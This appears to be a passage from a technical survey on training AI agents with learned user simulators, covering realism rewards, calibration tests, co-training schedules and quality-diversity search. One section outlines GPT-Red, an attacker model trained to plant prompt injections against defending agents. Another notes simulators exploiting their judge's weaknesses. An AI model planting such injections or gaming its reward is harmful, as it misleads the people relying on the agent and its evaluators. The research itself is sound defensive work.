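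Suppose a real customer's scores are 2, 2, 3, 4. A simulated customer whose scores are 2, 3, 4 has a D of 0, because the program can match her first score to both of the real customer's 2s. She loses only a little for finishing one turn early. A simulated customer who stays at 2 throughout has a D of 3 and also loses reward through η. When updating the simulator, Chen and colleagues give less credit to turns after which the sequences diverge.

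In the recorded conversations, 51.24% of customers gave their contact details. General-purpose models prompted to play the same customers did so 5.8% to 79.7% of the time, and models built for role-play did so 9.9% to 26.2% of the time. TRACER's 7-billion-parameter simulator beat the best alternative by 11.4 points on F1, which balances missed and false predictions of who would give their details.

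This reward suits a simulator that will later be frozen. Chen and colleagues trained their simulator with a fixed assistant, so the recorded outcome was a reasonable target. In co-training, the agent should eventually persuade customers whom the old assistant lost. If the simulator were still rewarded for reproducing the recorded refusals, it would learn to refuse the better agent too.

### How MIMESIS trains its users

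*MIMESIS*, from Meta, gives the fullest account of a simulator that learns from human data and then trains an agent. The simulator has versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters, both based on Qwen3.5, and training has three stages.

The simulator first learns to predict users' messages from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections of conversations. It then trains on ThoughtTrace, 2,155 conversations whose participants reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. This stage teaches it to write a thought, hidden from the agent, before each message. The finished 9-billion-parameter model once again reasoned before answering the MISTAKES questions, writing a median of 583 words, and scored 63.0.

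In the last stage, the simulator learns by GRPO on 24 tasks at once. Of these, 23 come from SOUL, a collection of tests of human simulation, and GPT-5.5 serves as the judge. The remaining task teaches difficult behaviour. To define it, GPT-5.6 read the ThoughtTrace conversations, marked 862 instances of uncooperative behaviour and grouped them into 13 kinds:

- **Information.** The user judges the answer by a standard she never stated, avoids a clarifying question, omits something and then blames the assistant, asserts something false, or contradicts herself.
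- **The request.** She adds requirements after the assistant has made progress, keeps asking for something impossible, switches goals abruptly, adds restrictions that rule out the proposed solution, packs many demands into one message, or leaves before the matter is settled.
- **Tone.** She complains impatiently without saying what is wrong, or belittles the assistant.

The simulator practises these in customer support scenarios with a frozen support agent, for up to eight user messages. A third of the scenarios have no assigned behaviour. The judge scores whether the behaviour appears (e), whether it comes at a suitable moment (p), whether the messages sound natural (n) and whether the user stays consistent with the task (c):

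reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

The program halves this if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of acting it out. At first, 41% of the larger model's conversations had this fault, with messages such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". After 50 updates, the fault had largely disappeared.

The reward does not depend on whether the agent fails, and there is no KL penalty. The instructions require withheld facts to be available to the user and impossible requests to conflict with a stated policy. But consistency makes up only a tenth of the reward, so a simulated user that breaks the scenario completely can still score 0.9.

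The proportion of difficult scenarios in training isn't realistic either. Two-thirds of the training scenarios contain difficult behaviour, compared with at most 40% of the ThoughtTrace conversations, even if every instance came from a different conversation. The simulator did learn to tell the two kinds of scenario apart, and scored 0.98 to 0.99 for cooperation when it had no difficult behaviour to act out.

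Training on the 13 behaviours made the simulator more realistic overall. The full model scored 80.2 on a τ-bench measure of agreement with human users, while an otherwise identical model trained without that task scored 73.9.

### What the agent gained, and from which part

The researchers then froze the 9-billion-parameter simulator and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent for 100 updates in five environments, including τ-bench. They trained another agent in the same way with GPT-5.5 as the user.

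A third agent trained with MIMESIS and an additional coaching method. After each conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have answered better. A copy of the agent reads the note and scores the original answer again, token by token. Each token gets the weight

weight = sigmoid(5 × (log-probability with the note − log-probability without it))

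where the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A token that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of 0.97, and one that it makes half as likely gets 0.03. The agent then trains to repeat its answer, mostly the tokens with high weights, alongside the usual GRPO update.

The test used eight environments, three of them new to the agents, and nine user models that had no part in training:

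| User in the test | Score when trained with GPT-5.5 | Gain from training with MIMESIS instead | Further gain from coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.33 | +4.55 | +0.21 |
| Sotopia-7B | 24.72 | +4.28 | +2.35 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26.85 | +4.25 | +1.29 |
| HumanLM-8B | 26.96 | +3.71 | +1.86 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.51 | +3.70 | +1.71 |
| Osim-8B | 25.68 | +3.59 | +0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.53 | +3.20 | +1.24 |
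| Ditto-8B | 27.59 | +2.17 | +2.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.75 | +1.46 | +2.57 |
| Mean | 26.10 | +3.43 | +1.56 |

Changing the simulator added 3.43 points on average and coaching added another 1.56, so the simulator accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. The MIMESIS agent was ahead even with GPT-5.6 as the user, a setting that might be expected to favor an agent trained with GPT-5.5.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the paper describes these scores as means across the environments, but they don't match the plain means of the scores it lists, and it gives no margins of error. The gain also varied by environment. In FunctionGym, changing the simulator raised the average over the nine users from 6.3 to 20.5. On τ-bench, the change raised it only from 14.1 to 15.6, or about two tasks in 165, and coaching lowered it again to 14.3.

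Coaching also made the agent less persuasive with some users. In the persuasion environment, the untrained agent scored 54.76 with Claude Sonnet 5, while the coached agent scored 28.17. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the scores were 32.94 and 13.89.

The experiment also doesn't show which property of the simulator helped, because GPT-5.5 and MIMESIS differ in data, size, manner and difficulty. The researchers removed the 13 behaviours to see how realistic the simulator would be without them, but didn't train an agent with that version. They haven't tested any of the agents with people.

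### How realism rewards fail

A simulator can write like a customer and still make decisions a customer wouldn't. In the τ-bench comparison, an untrained Qwen3-8B model matched people's communication style more closely than MIMESIS-9B did, scoring 58.73 out of 100 against 51.75. But agents' success rates with the Qwen model were far from their success rates with people.

A simulator can also exaggerate a trait. One τ-bench customer, Aarav Anderson, is a private person who wants to exchange a desk lamp for the cheapest one. The human who played him asked why the shop needed his name and ZIP code, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details straight away. MIMESIS-4B hesitated before giving them, but MIMESIS-9B refused throughout and asked for a transfer, which made a solvable task impossible. MIMESIS-9B is still more realistic than MIMESIS-4B on most of the paper's measures.

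Realistic users can be less demanding than expected. In another example, an assistant tells an English learner that it has added commas when it hasn't. The real user thanked the assistant, and so did MIMESIS, while three frontier models pointed out the mistake. Training an agent only with realistic users might therefore miss errors that a more attentive simulator would catch. A separate check on the agent's accuracy would be better than making every simulated user look for mistakes.

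Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may learn to exploit its judge's weaknesses, as the simulators in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* did by writing long messages and repeating turns. A test with the same judge can't reveal this. This is a reason for some caution about MIMESIS-9B's overall score of 65.7 on SOUL, just ahead of Claude Opus 5's 64.9. MIMESIS-9B was trained on tasks from the same collection, and GPT-5.5 was the judge in training and in the parts of the evaluation that needed one.

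Judges also disagree about how large an improvement is. Three models judged single replies from MIMESIS against those from Osim-8B, a simulator trained on human conversations. Claude Opus 5 preferred MIMESIS 60.6% of the time and Osim-8B 15.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash preferred MIMESIS 42.6% of the time and Osim-8B 24.2%.

Rewarding realism can remove rare users from the simulation. Suppose a judge gives an average reward of 0.6 to ordinary shoppers and 0.5 to shoppers who dispute every step, because disputes look slightly less typical. Without a penalty for changing the mix of users, the simulator maximizes its reward by playing only ordinary shoppers. Each conversation is then believable, but the agent never encounters a dispute.

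A KL penalty of the form used above does little to prevent this. Removing the 1% of shoppers who dispute every step and scaling up the others produces a KL divergence of only about 0.01. The difficulty term in the combined objective keeps the disputing shoppers in, because the agent fails with them so often.

A discriminator that retrains every round can also lead the simulator to produce rare kinds of users more often. If real shoppers dispute every step 1% of the time and simulated ones 0.1% of the time, a conversation like this is ten times as likely to be real as simulated, so an accurate discriminator rewards it. But the simulator has to produce the behaviour occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. Zhu and colleagues found that about 0.5% of real users' messages were aggressive towards the chatbot, while GPT-4o's simulated users were almost never aggressive.

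### Testing the sentence, the conversation and the failure rate

A Turing test on single replies is the easiest realism test to run and to pass. RealUserSim, a benchmark of 600 recorded chatbot conversations, compares whole conversations on five qualities. A test of persona alone would have shown almost no difference between GPT-5.5 and MIMESIS-9B, which matched the human's persona in 99.3% and 99.4% of conversations, respectively. But GPT-5.5 matched the pacing, or how the conversation unfolds over its turns, in only 49.6%, compared with 91.2% for MIMESIS-9B.

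Neither result shows whether the simulator makes an agent's task as hard as people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* offers a test for this, which *MIMESIS* applied on τ-bench with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, 82.4% to 84.4% with frontier models playing the users, and about 48% with two untrained Qwen3.5 models. Depending on the simulator, a developer could therefore overestimate the agent's success rate by up to 21 points or underestimate it by up to 16.

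The overall success rate can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds with people on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and with a simulator on 70% and 50%. If the two kinds are equally common, both averages are 60%. The Sim2Real method therefore groups tasks by difficulty and averages the absolute differences:

calibration error = Σ (share of tasks in the group × |success with simulator − success with people|)

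In practice, it seems that a simulator can come close to the human success rate overall and still be poorly calibrated. *MIMESIS* reports that every trained simulator came within 10.3 points of the overall human success rate, yet Sotopia-7B had a calibration error of 0.202.

The method also measures how users write, what they disclose, how they handle clarification and how they react to the agent's errors. For each feature, it compares the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

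agreement = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

If people write 10 words per message and simulated users write 20, the agreement is 67. This compares averages, so a simulator whose users all write exactly 10 words gets 100 even if real messages range from 2 words to 40. The human row in the table comes from comparing people with one another, so it shows roughly the best score one could expect:

| User | Communication style | Reaction to errors | Calibration error |
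|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.35 | 93.53 | 0.081 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 51.75 | 92.54 | 0.069 |
| Osim-8B | 62.12 | 90.49 | 0.135 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.20 | 82.78 | 0.188 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.06 | 60.51 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 58.73 | 58.74 | 0.469 |

MIMESIS-9B matched the human failure rate about as closely as people matched one another's, but on another benchmark a judge distinguished its conversations from human ones 88.7% of the time. Calibration error is probably the most important of these measures for training an agent, because success and failure determine the reward. However, it can't show that the agent fails for the same reasons with simulated users as with human ones. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of problem categories comes closer to showing this.

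### Difficulty and realism in one objective

None of these works trains a simulator for both difficulty and agreement with real human data. MIMESIS, the Slingshot AI simulators, Turing rewards and TRACER learn from real conversations, but none is rewarded when an agent fails. RL-ADA rewards its simulated customers when the agent fails and when their messages sound realistic, but does not compare them with recorded customers. StressSim searches for failures and uses language models to judge plausibility.

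The combined objective may be hard to use because it exponentially magnifies small errors in the estimated failure rate. A failure rate of 0.9 estimated from eight conversations has a standard error of about 0.11. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the user's weight by a factor of nearly three. The human-like model is also least reliable for rare users, since a type that makes up 1% of users would appear only about 22 times in a collection the size of ThoughtTrace.

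A fair test would make three copies of a simulator trained on human conversations. The first would stay frozen, the second would train only to make the agent fail, and the third would train for the same goal with the KL penalty. Each copy would then be used to train a separate agent for the same number of conversations, and the agents would be compared in conversations with human users. If the agent trained with the third copy did best, the gain would come from combining difficulty with realism, since all three simulators would have learned from the same human data.

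## Update schedules and populations of users

Training results depend on when each model learns and which opponents it meets, as well as on how the developer balances difficulty against realism. An agent and an adversarial user simulator can each keep beating the other's latest version while neither improves overall. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), a study of predator and prey robots, warns that lasting progress is only one possible outcome of such a contest and that earlier experiments had not shown it.

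### A cycle with three shoppers

Suppose a shop's agent can follow one of three habits. It can act on the first request at once, read the request back and wait for a yes, or explain every option before doing anything. The simulator can play three types of shopper. One is in a hurry and leaves if the conversation drags on, one changes her mind after her first request, and one is undecided and can't say yes or no until she has heard her options. The agent's success rates, all invented, are:

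| Agent's habit | Hurried | Changes her mind | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Confirms first | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains every option | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the agent starts by acting immediately, the simulator learns to play shoppers who change their minds, and the agent's success rate falls to 0%. The agent then learns to confirm first, and its success rate returns to 100%. The simulator switches to undecided shoppers, and the agent learns to explain every option. The simulator then switches to hurried shoppers, and the agent goes back to acting immediately. After six rounds, the agent is back where it began, even though the model being trained succeeded completely in each round. A developer who tests the agent after each of its own training rounds sees a 100% success rate every time.

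An agent that picks one of the three habits at random succeeds half the time with every type of shopper, since (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. No simulator can push its success rate lower, but an agent that always uses the same habit never succeeds with one type of shopper.

A language model could do even better by working out which type of shopper it is talking to and changing its behavior during the conversation. But it can learn to do this only if training includes all three types at about the same time.

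### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent or mix of opponents. For example, confirming first is the agent's best response to shoppers who change their minds. In an equilibrium, both sides play best responses to each other. The shop is in equilibrium when the agent uses each of its three habits a third of the time and the simulator plays each of its three shoppers a third of the time.

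Exploitability measures how far a pair is from equilibrium, by adding up what each side could gain by switching to a best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, define it for any number of players. When the simulator's reward is 1 minus the agent's success, it simplifies to

exploitability = best success rate any agent could have with this simulator − worst success rate any simulator could force on this agent

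The equal mixtures have an exploitability of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In the cycle, exploitability is 1 after every round, because there is always a habit that succeeds with the current shopper and a shopper that defeats the current habit. Narayanan and colleagues used a stable win rate as a stand-in for low exploitability, but a stable win rate shows only that the latest training changed little.

For language models, exploitability can't be computed exactly because nobody can search every possible simulator. A developer can get a lower bound by freezing the agent, training a new simulator against it, and measuring how much the agent's success rate drops.

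### Telling cycling from forgetting

Cycling and forgetting can look alike but have different causes. In the shop, the success rates cause cycling, because every habit fails with some user. Forgetting happens when an agent loses a skill it could have kept. It can also cause cycling, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes as an agent "chasing its tail".

To see either, a developer saves copies of both models during training, called checkpoints, and tests every agent checkpoint with every simulator checkpoint. The cycle in the shop would produce this table:

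| Agent checkpoint | Simulator 1 (changes her mind) | Simulator 2 (undecided) | Simulator 3 (hurried) | Simulator 4 (changes her mind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (confirms first) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 (explains) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 (acts at once) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (confirms first) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each agent succeeds with the simulator it has just trained with and fails with the next one. The fourth row repeats the first. Reading down the first column separates the possible patterns, here with invented figures for forgetting and progress:

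| Success with simulator 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgetting | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Lasting progress | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the agent is only forgetting, its score falls and stays down because the simulator has moved on to new users. A recovery suggests a cycle but doesn't show what causes it. To find the cause, the developer can train a copy of the agent on an equal mix of all the saved simulators. If the copy does well with all of them, the skills were compatible and the agent had been forgetting. If it improves with some only by getting worse with others, the skills may really conflict.

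Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that games like chess, where both sides choose from the same strategies, split into two parts. In the transitive part, every player has a rating and the difference in ratings decides the result. In the cyclic part, every player's wins and losses cancel out. The theorem doesn't cover agents and users, because they have different roles, but comparing average scores provides a similar check. If agents differ mainly in their average scores, a better agent is better with nearly every user. In the shop every average is 0.5, so the score depends entirely on which agent meets which user.

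Experimental results can be closer to the transitive case. Suh and colleagues found that the assistant trained with a simulator of real users' messages earned the most reward with every simulator they tested, including ones not used in its training.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a table can also hide a cycle if it leaves out some opponents. Without undecided shoppers, for example, confirming first would average 0.75 and never fail completely. Narayanan and colleagues ran only five of the nine possible matches between their three agents and three customers. They didn't test the final agent with the original customer, which would have been the most direct check for forgetting.

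### Simultaneous and alternating updates

With simultaneous updates, the program runs a batch of conversations and uses it to update both models. This gets the most training out of each conversation, but each model's opponent changes with every batch.

An agent and a simulator that train together can also overfit to each other. Lanctot and colleagues tested this with a laser-tag game in which two players learned at the same time. They repeated the training with different random seeds, then paired players from different runs. These players earned 34.2% less reward than with their own training partners on one small map, and 71.7% less on another map. When the players only had to gather apples, the loss was 0.3%, presumably because they didn't need to coordinate. A developer can run the same test by co-training twice and swapping the simulators.

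Alternating updates, which Liu and Lane used, hold each learner's opponent fixed, but each conversation trains only one model, so the same number of updates takes about twice as many conversations. This schedule removes the problem of a moving target, but the agent in the shop still cycles under it, although Narayanan and colleagues argue that it avoids the cycling that simultaneous training can cause. Long phases make cycling more likely because each model has time to specialize completely.

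### Replaying old opponents

A program can save earlier opponents and reuse them later in training. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper on Chinese chess, lists several ways to choose them, including picking a random past opponent, picking the best one so far, and using a mixture of 80% latest and 20% random past opponents.

That mixture wouldn't stop the cycle in the shop. Suppose 80% of conversations use the latest shopper, who changes her mind, and the rest are spread evenly over all three types. Confirming first scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, while explaining every option scores 0.5 and acting at once scores 0.1, so an agent with a single habit would still switch to confirming. Replay is more useful for an agent that can tell shoppers apart, because the agent keeps practising what it learned earlier.

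A pool of old opponents can include weak ones. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) practises against a league of its best earlier versions, a wider collection of its past versions, and hand-written players with deliberate flaws. In customer service, hand-written users like those of Shim and colleagues could serve as the flawed players.

### Fictitious play and response oracles

In fictitious play, each new model trains against an equal mix of all the opposing models so far. In the shop example, the agent starts by acting at once. The simulator responds with shoppers who change their minds, and the agent responds by confirming first. The simulator's best response to an equal mix of those two habits is an undecided shopper, and the agent's best response to an equal mix of the two shoppers is to explain every option. The simulator now faces all three habits equally often, so every type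 of shopper gives the same result. If it adds the hurried shopper, both sides have reached the equilibrium mix.

Real games take many more rounds, and the guarantee applies to the average of all the models, not to the newest one. A developer would therefore have to serve each customer with a randomly chosen past agent or train a final agent with all the simulators. The final agent is probably the better choice because it can learn to adapt to each customer.

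Lanctot and colleagues' policy-space response oracles (PSRO) generalize this method. An "oracle" here is a training run that finds an approximate best response:

1. Start with one or more models on each side.
2. Test every agent with every simulator and record the average rewards in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each side should play each of its models, for example by calculating an equilibrium.
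4. Train a new agent against the simulators' mix and a new simulator against the agents' mix.
5. Add both to the collection, fill in the missing cells and repeat.

PSRO becomes the alternating schedule that cycles if the mix always contains only the newest opponent, and fictitious play if it weights all opponents equally. Lanctot and colleagues also give every model a minimum probability, so that training still includes opponents the calculated equilibrium leaves out.

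In laser tag, a parallel version with ten levels of players reduced the loss with unfamiliar partners from 34.2% to 5.5% on the first map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the second. Using only the top-level players instead of the mixture raised the loss to 14.7% on the first map but lowered it to 11.8% on the second. The calculated weights may matter less than having a collection of opponents at all. In two games about dividing limited resources, Balduzzi and colleagues found that equal weights did about as well as equilibrium weights, and both did much better than training against only the latest opponent.

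### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II using a large population of agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league with three types of agent. Main agents try to beat every agent in the league, main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The program regularly saves frozen copies of all three types as future opponents. Each time it saves a copy of a main exploiter, it resets that exploiter to a model that imitates human players. It resets league exploiters in the same way some of the time.

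Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against past players, favouring the ones that beat them most. The other 15% went to past main exploiters and to earlier main agents they could no longer beat. DeepMind's main lesson was that a good training partner doesn't have to be a strong all-round player. An exploiter is useful if it exposes one flaw, even if most other players can beat it.

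In a smaller experiment, simple self-play also produced strong agents, but they were more likely to lose to their own past versions. In the full league, newer main agents consistently beat older ones. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents nine to three in training, but that can't account for such a large gap.

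A user simulator could take the exploiter's role, and resetting it to a human-like model would limit how far its language drifts. But AlphaStar's way of choosing opponents needs to change, because it favours those the agent rarely beats. In StarCraft these are strong players, but in customer service they may be users nobody could satisfy. AlphaStar's main weighting is (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's success rate against an opponent and p sets how strongly the weighting favours hard opponents. With p = 2 and success rates of 95%, 50% and 0% against three opponents, the third gets 80% of the games.

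Vinyals and colleagues' alternative weighting, x(1 − x), avoids this problem. It is the same as Rutherford and colleagues' learnability, so it also leaves out fair users who are still too hard for the agent.

### What each schedule costs

The table assumes K rounds of training on each side:

| Schedule | Saved models | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | None required | Each one trains both models |
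| Alternating | The current frozen opponent | About twice as many for the same number of updates |
| Replay | Up to 2K | More than simultaneous updates, since an old opponent doesn't learn |
| Fictitious play | 2K | K training runs on each side |
| PSRO | 2K | K training runs on each side, plus tests of K² pairs |
| AlphaStar's league | Almost 900 | Twelve agents in training for 44 days, plus tests between players |

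Storage is usually a smaller problem than testing. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so ten agents and ten simulators take 320 gigabytes. Saving only small sets of added weights, like those Narayanan and colleagues trained, takes far less. But testing every agent with every simulator, at 200 conversations for each of the 100 pairs, takes 20,000 conversations. That is more than half as many as Zhao and colleagues used in their entire training run. Adding one more agent and one more simulator creates 21 new pairs, which require another 4,200 conversations.

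Copying AlphaStar's league with limited compute can fail. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that giving exploiters as many training steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per period. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to keep up with the main agent.

### When the simulator also earns reward for realism

The guarantee for fictitious play applies to two-player zero-sum games. If the simulator also earns reward for realism or validity, the game is no longer exactly zero-sum. How much this matters depends on whether the agent can affect the extra reward.

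Let S be the agent's success and r a realism bonus that depends only on the type of shopper. The simulator's reward is 1 − S + r. The agent can't change r, so subtracting it from the agent's reward would leave its best responses the same. The two rewards would then add up to a constant:

(S − r) + (1 − S + r) = 1

Fictitious play therefore still converges, but to a different result. If hurried shoppers earn a bonus of 0.3 and the others earn none, the equilibrium agent acts at once 53% of the time, confirms first 33% and explains every option 13%. It succeeds with 70% of hurried shoppers and 40% of each other type. The bonus lowers the agent's worst success rate from 50% to 40%, but the agent does better with the shoppers the developer considers realistic.

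This no longer works if a judge scores realism from the whole conversation. For example, a clumsy question from the agent might make the shopper's answer look unnatural and lower both sides' reward. In such games, average play may never settle, and some equilibria may be worse for the agent than others. Arkhangorodsky and colleagues' "opposite day" was one of the worse ones. Lanctot and colleagues warn that training against one equilibrium can overfit to it. Low exploitability in these games means that neither side can easily gain by changing its strategy, but the agent may still be unable to cope with the worst valid user.

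### GPT-Red

The largest experiment of this type comes from security. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI trained a language model to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or email. The attacker and several defending agents learned at the same time:

1. The program picks a task, a defender and a place where the attacker may insert something.
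2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one.
3. The program checks that the attack follows the rules and gives a reward of 0 if it doesn't.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and completes the original task. Both then update.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training against several defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others.

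Wallace and colleagues also compared three attackers as training partners for a smaller defender: one that was frozen, one that was frozen but could test its drafts, and one that trained alongside the defender. The defender's resistance to unfamiliar attacks improved fastest and ended highest when the attacker trained too. When only the attacker trained, it improved mainly against the defender it trained with and did worse against others, though they give no figures for this last result.

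The checkpoint table shows little sign that the attacker cycled or forgot. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender.

Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. On one difficult class of attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison with frozen attackers is better evidence that training the adversary helps.

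GPT-Red supports using several opponents and letting the adversary learn. But it avoids the hardest problem in simulating customers, because a defender can ignore a planted instruction and still finish its task, while an agent can't ignore the customer messages that define its task.

### Choosing a schedule and deciding when to stop

None of the experiments on user simulators described so far compares different update ratios, so the numbers in this procedure are only starting points:

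1. Train the agent with the original frozen simulator until it stops improving, then save both models.
2. Let the success rate in valid conversations set the update ratio. Between 20% and 80%, update the agent about four times for each simulator update. Above 80%, train the simulator more. Below 20%, freeze it and train only the agent.
3. Save both models at regular intervals. Use the latest simulator for about half of the agent's conversations and saved ones for the rest, always including the original. Favour simulators with whom the agent succeeds about half the time, and remove any that produce invalid or unsolvable users.
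4. Every few checkpoints, test all the saved agents with all the saved simulators. Track each agent's lowest score as well as its average, because a good average can hide one forgotten type of user.
5. When the lowest score stops rising, freeze the agent and train a fresh copy of the original simulator against it. Do the same against an early agent, with the same amount of training.

The 20% and 80% limits keep most GRPO groups mixed. Favouring the agent is a precaution, because a simulator can probably learn to obstruct more easily than the agent can learn to help. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) notes that a contest is more likely to break down when the problem favours one side.

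A stable win rate is ambiguous on its own, and the fresh simulators in the last step help to explain it. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes populations that repeatedly appear to improve without getting better by any objective measure. A win rate can also level off because both models have stopped exploring, as RL-ADA's customer may have done.

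If the fresh simulator finds new, valid ways to make the latest agent fail, training should continue with that simulator added to the collection. If it lowers the early agent's success but not the latest agent's, the agent has probably learned to handle the users this kind of training can produce, and the developer can stop. If it lowers neither, the developer learns little from the test, because the simulator may be as weak as the exploiters in *TStarBot-X*. The simulator may need longer training or a deliberate search for new types of user.

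## Searching for varied users

Training a simulator for reward alone tends to produce one successful tactic, and replaying saved simulators brings back only users the agent has already met. Quality-diversity search deliberately looks for new kinds of user. The developer chooses which traits should vary, and the program keeps the best user it finds for each combination of those traits, rather than only the best one overall.

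Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, explain why the single worst user is of little use. They searched for simulated people who make a joystick-controlled robot arm fail. The worst one pushes the joystick the wrong way throughout. Such a person is easy to find but unlikely to exist, and doesn't help the designers learn how much human error the robot can tolerate. A simulated Mei Davis who never identifies herself is just as uninformative.

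### How MAP-Elites works

MAP-Elites is one of the most widely used quality-diversity algorithms. It divides the space of behaviors into a grid, called an archive, and stores the best candidate found for each cell. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, describe these steps:

1. Choose measurable behaviors as the axes and divide each into intervals.
2. Generate some random candidates, test them and put them in their cells.
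3. Pick a stored candidate at random and make a slightly altered copy, called a mutation.
4. Test the copy, which gives it a score and a position on each axis.
5. If the cell at that position is empty, store the copy there. If not, keep whichever of the two candidates scores higher.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

If b(u) is the behavior of candidate u and f(u) is its score, the algorithm looks for the best candidate in every cell c:

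best(c) = the u with the highest f(u) among all u with b(u) in c

Searching all the cells together is usually more efficient than searching each one separately. A search only for impatient users, for example, would discard a patient user, even though a small change to that user might produce the best impatient one. Researchers judge the result by its coverage (the share of cells filled) and its QD-score (the sum of the scores in all the cells).

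### An archive of nine shoppers

Suppose a developer wants shoppers who differ in patience and in how much they say at the start. Patience is the number of questions a shopper answers before complaining, and completeness is the share of the necessary facts in her first message. A cell's score is the number of times the agent fails in five conversations. Early in the search, the archive might look like this:

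| | Gives every fact at once | Gives some facts | States only her request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never complains | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Complains after five questions | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Complains after two questions | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | empty |

The program picks the shopper in the middle cell, a version of Mei who gives her name but waits for the agent to ask for her order number. A language model rewrites the persona so that Mei is on her lunch break and answers only what the agent asks. Her goal stays the same, so the database recorded as correct still applies.

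The agent talks to the new Mei five times and fails four times. She supplies her details whenever the agent asks, so she passes a validity check like StressSim's. Her first message contains only her request and she complains after two questions, so the program stores her in the empty cell.

Another mutation produces a shopper for the cell to the left. The new shopper causes three failures and replaces the current occupant, who caused two. In a third mutation, Mei never gives her order number. The agent fails all five times, but the validity check keeps this version of her out of the archive.

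### Why five conversations are too few

The shopper who caused three failures may not be harder than the one who caused two. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 60% with the occupant and 40% with the new shopper. If each has five conversations, the new shopper will cause more failures 17% of the time and wrongly take the cell. If the rates are reversed, the new shopper should take the cell but will do so only 63% of the time.

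These errors build up if the program never retests an occupant. Suppose 20 shoppers compete for a cell and the agent's true failure rate is 40% with each of them. The chance that at least one causes four or five failures in her five conversations is 84%. A harder shopper, with a true rate of 60%, can beat a stored score of four only by causing five failures, which happens 8% of the time. She can't beat a stored score of five.

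In *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020), Canaan, Gao and colleagues used MAP-Elites to produce varied partners for a cooperative card game. They scored each candidate over 100 games. Whenever a candidate reached an occupied cell, they retested the occupant over 100 games with the same random seed, so that it couldn't keep its place because of an old lucky score. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest other remedies, such as using the results of similar candidates or running more trials as the archive improves.

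A developer could screen each new shopper with five conversations, then run 50 fresh conversations for each promising one and for the occupant it would replace. With 50 conversations each, the easier shopper in the first example would wrongly win only about 2% of the time.

### Choosing the axes

Canaan and colleagues used the card game Hanabi, in which players see one another's cards but not their own and can communicate only through limited hints. The two axes of their grid were how much a player knew about the cards it played and how often it gave a hint when it could. Each axis had 20 intervals, which made 400 cells.

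Each of three million-candidate runs filled 310 or 311 cells. Most of the empty cells were for players who rarely give hints but play only cards they know a lot about. Two such players would never give each other enough information. An empty cell in an archive of shoppers may also represent a contradictory combination, or the search may not have found a valid user yet.

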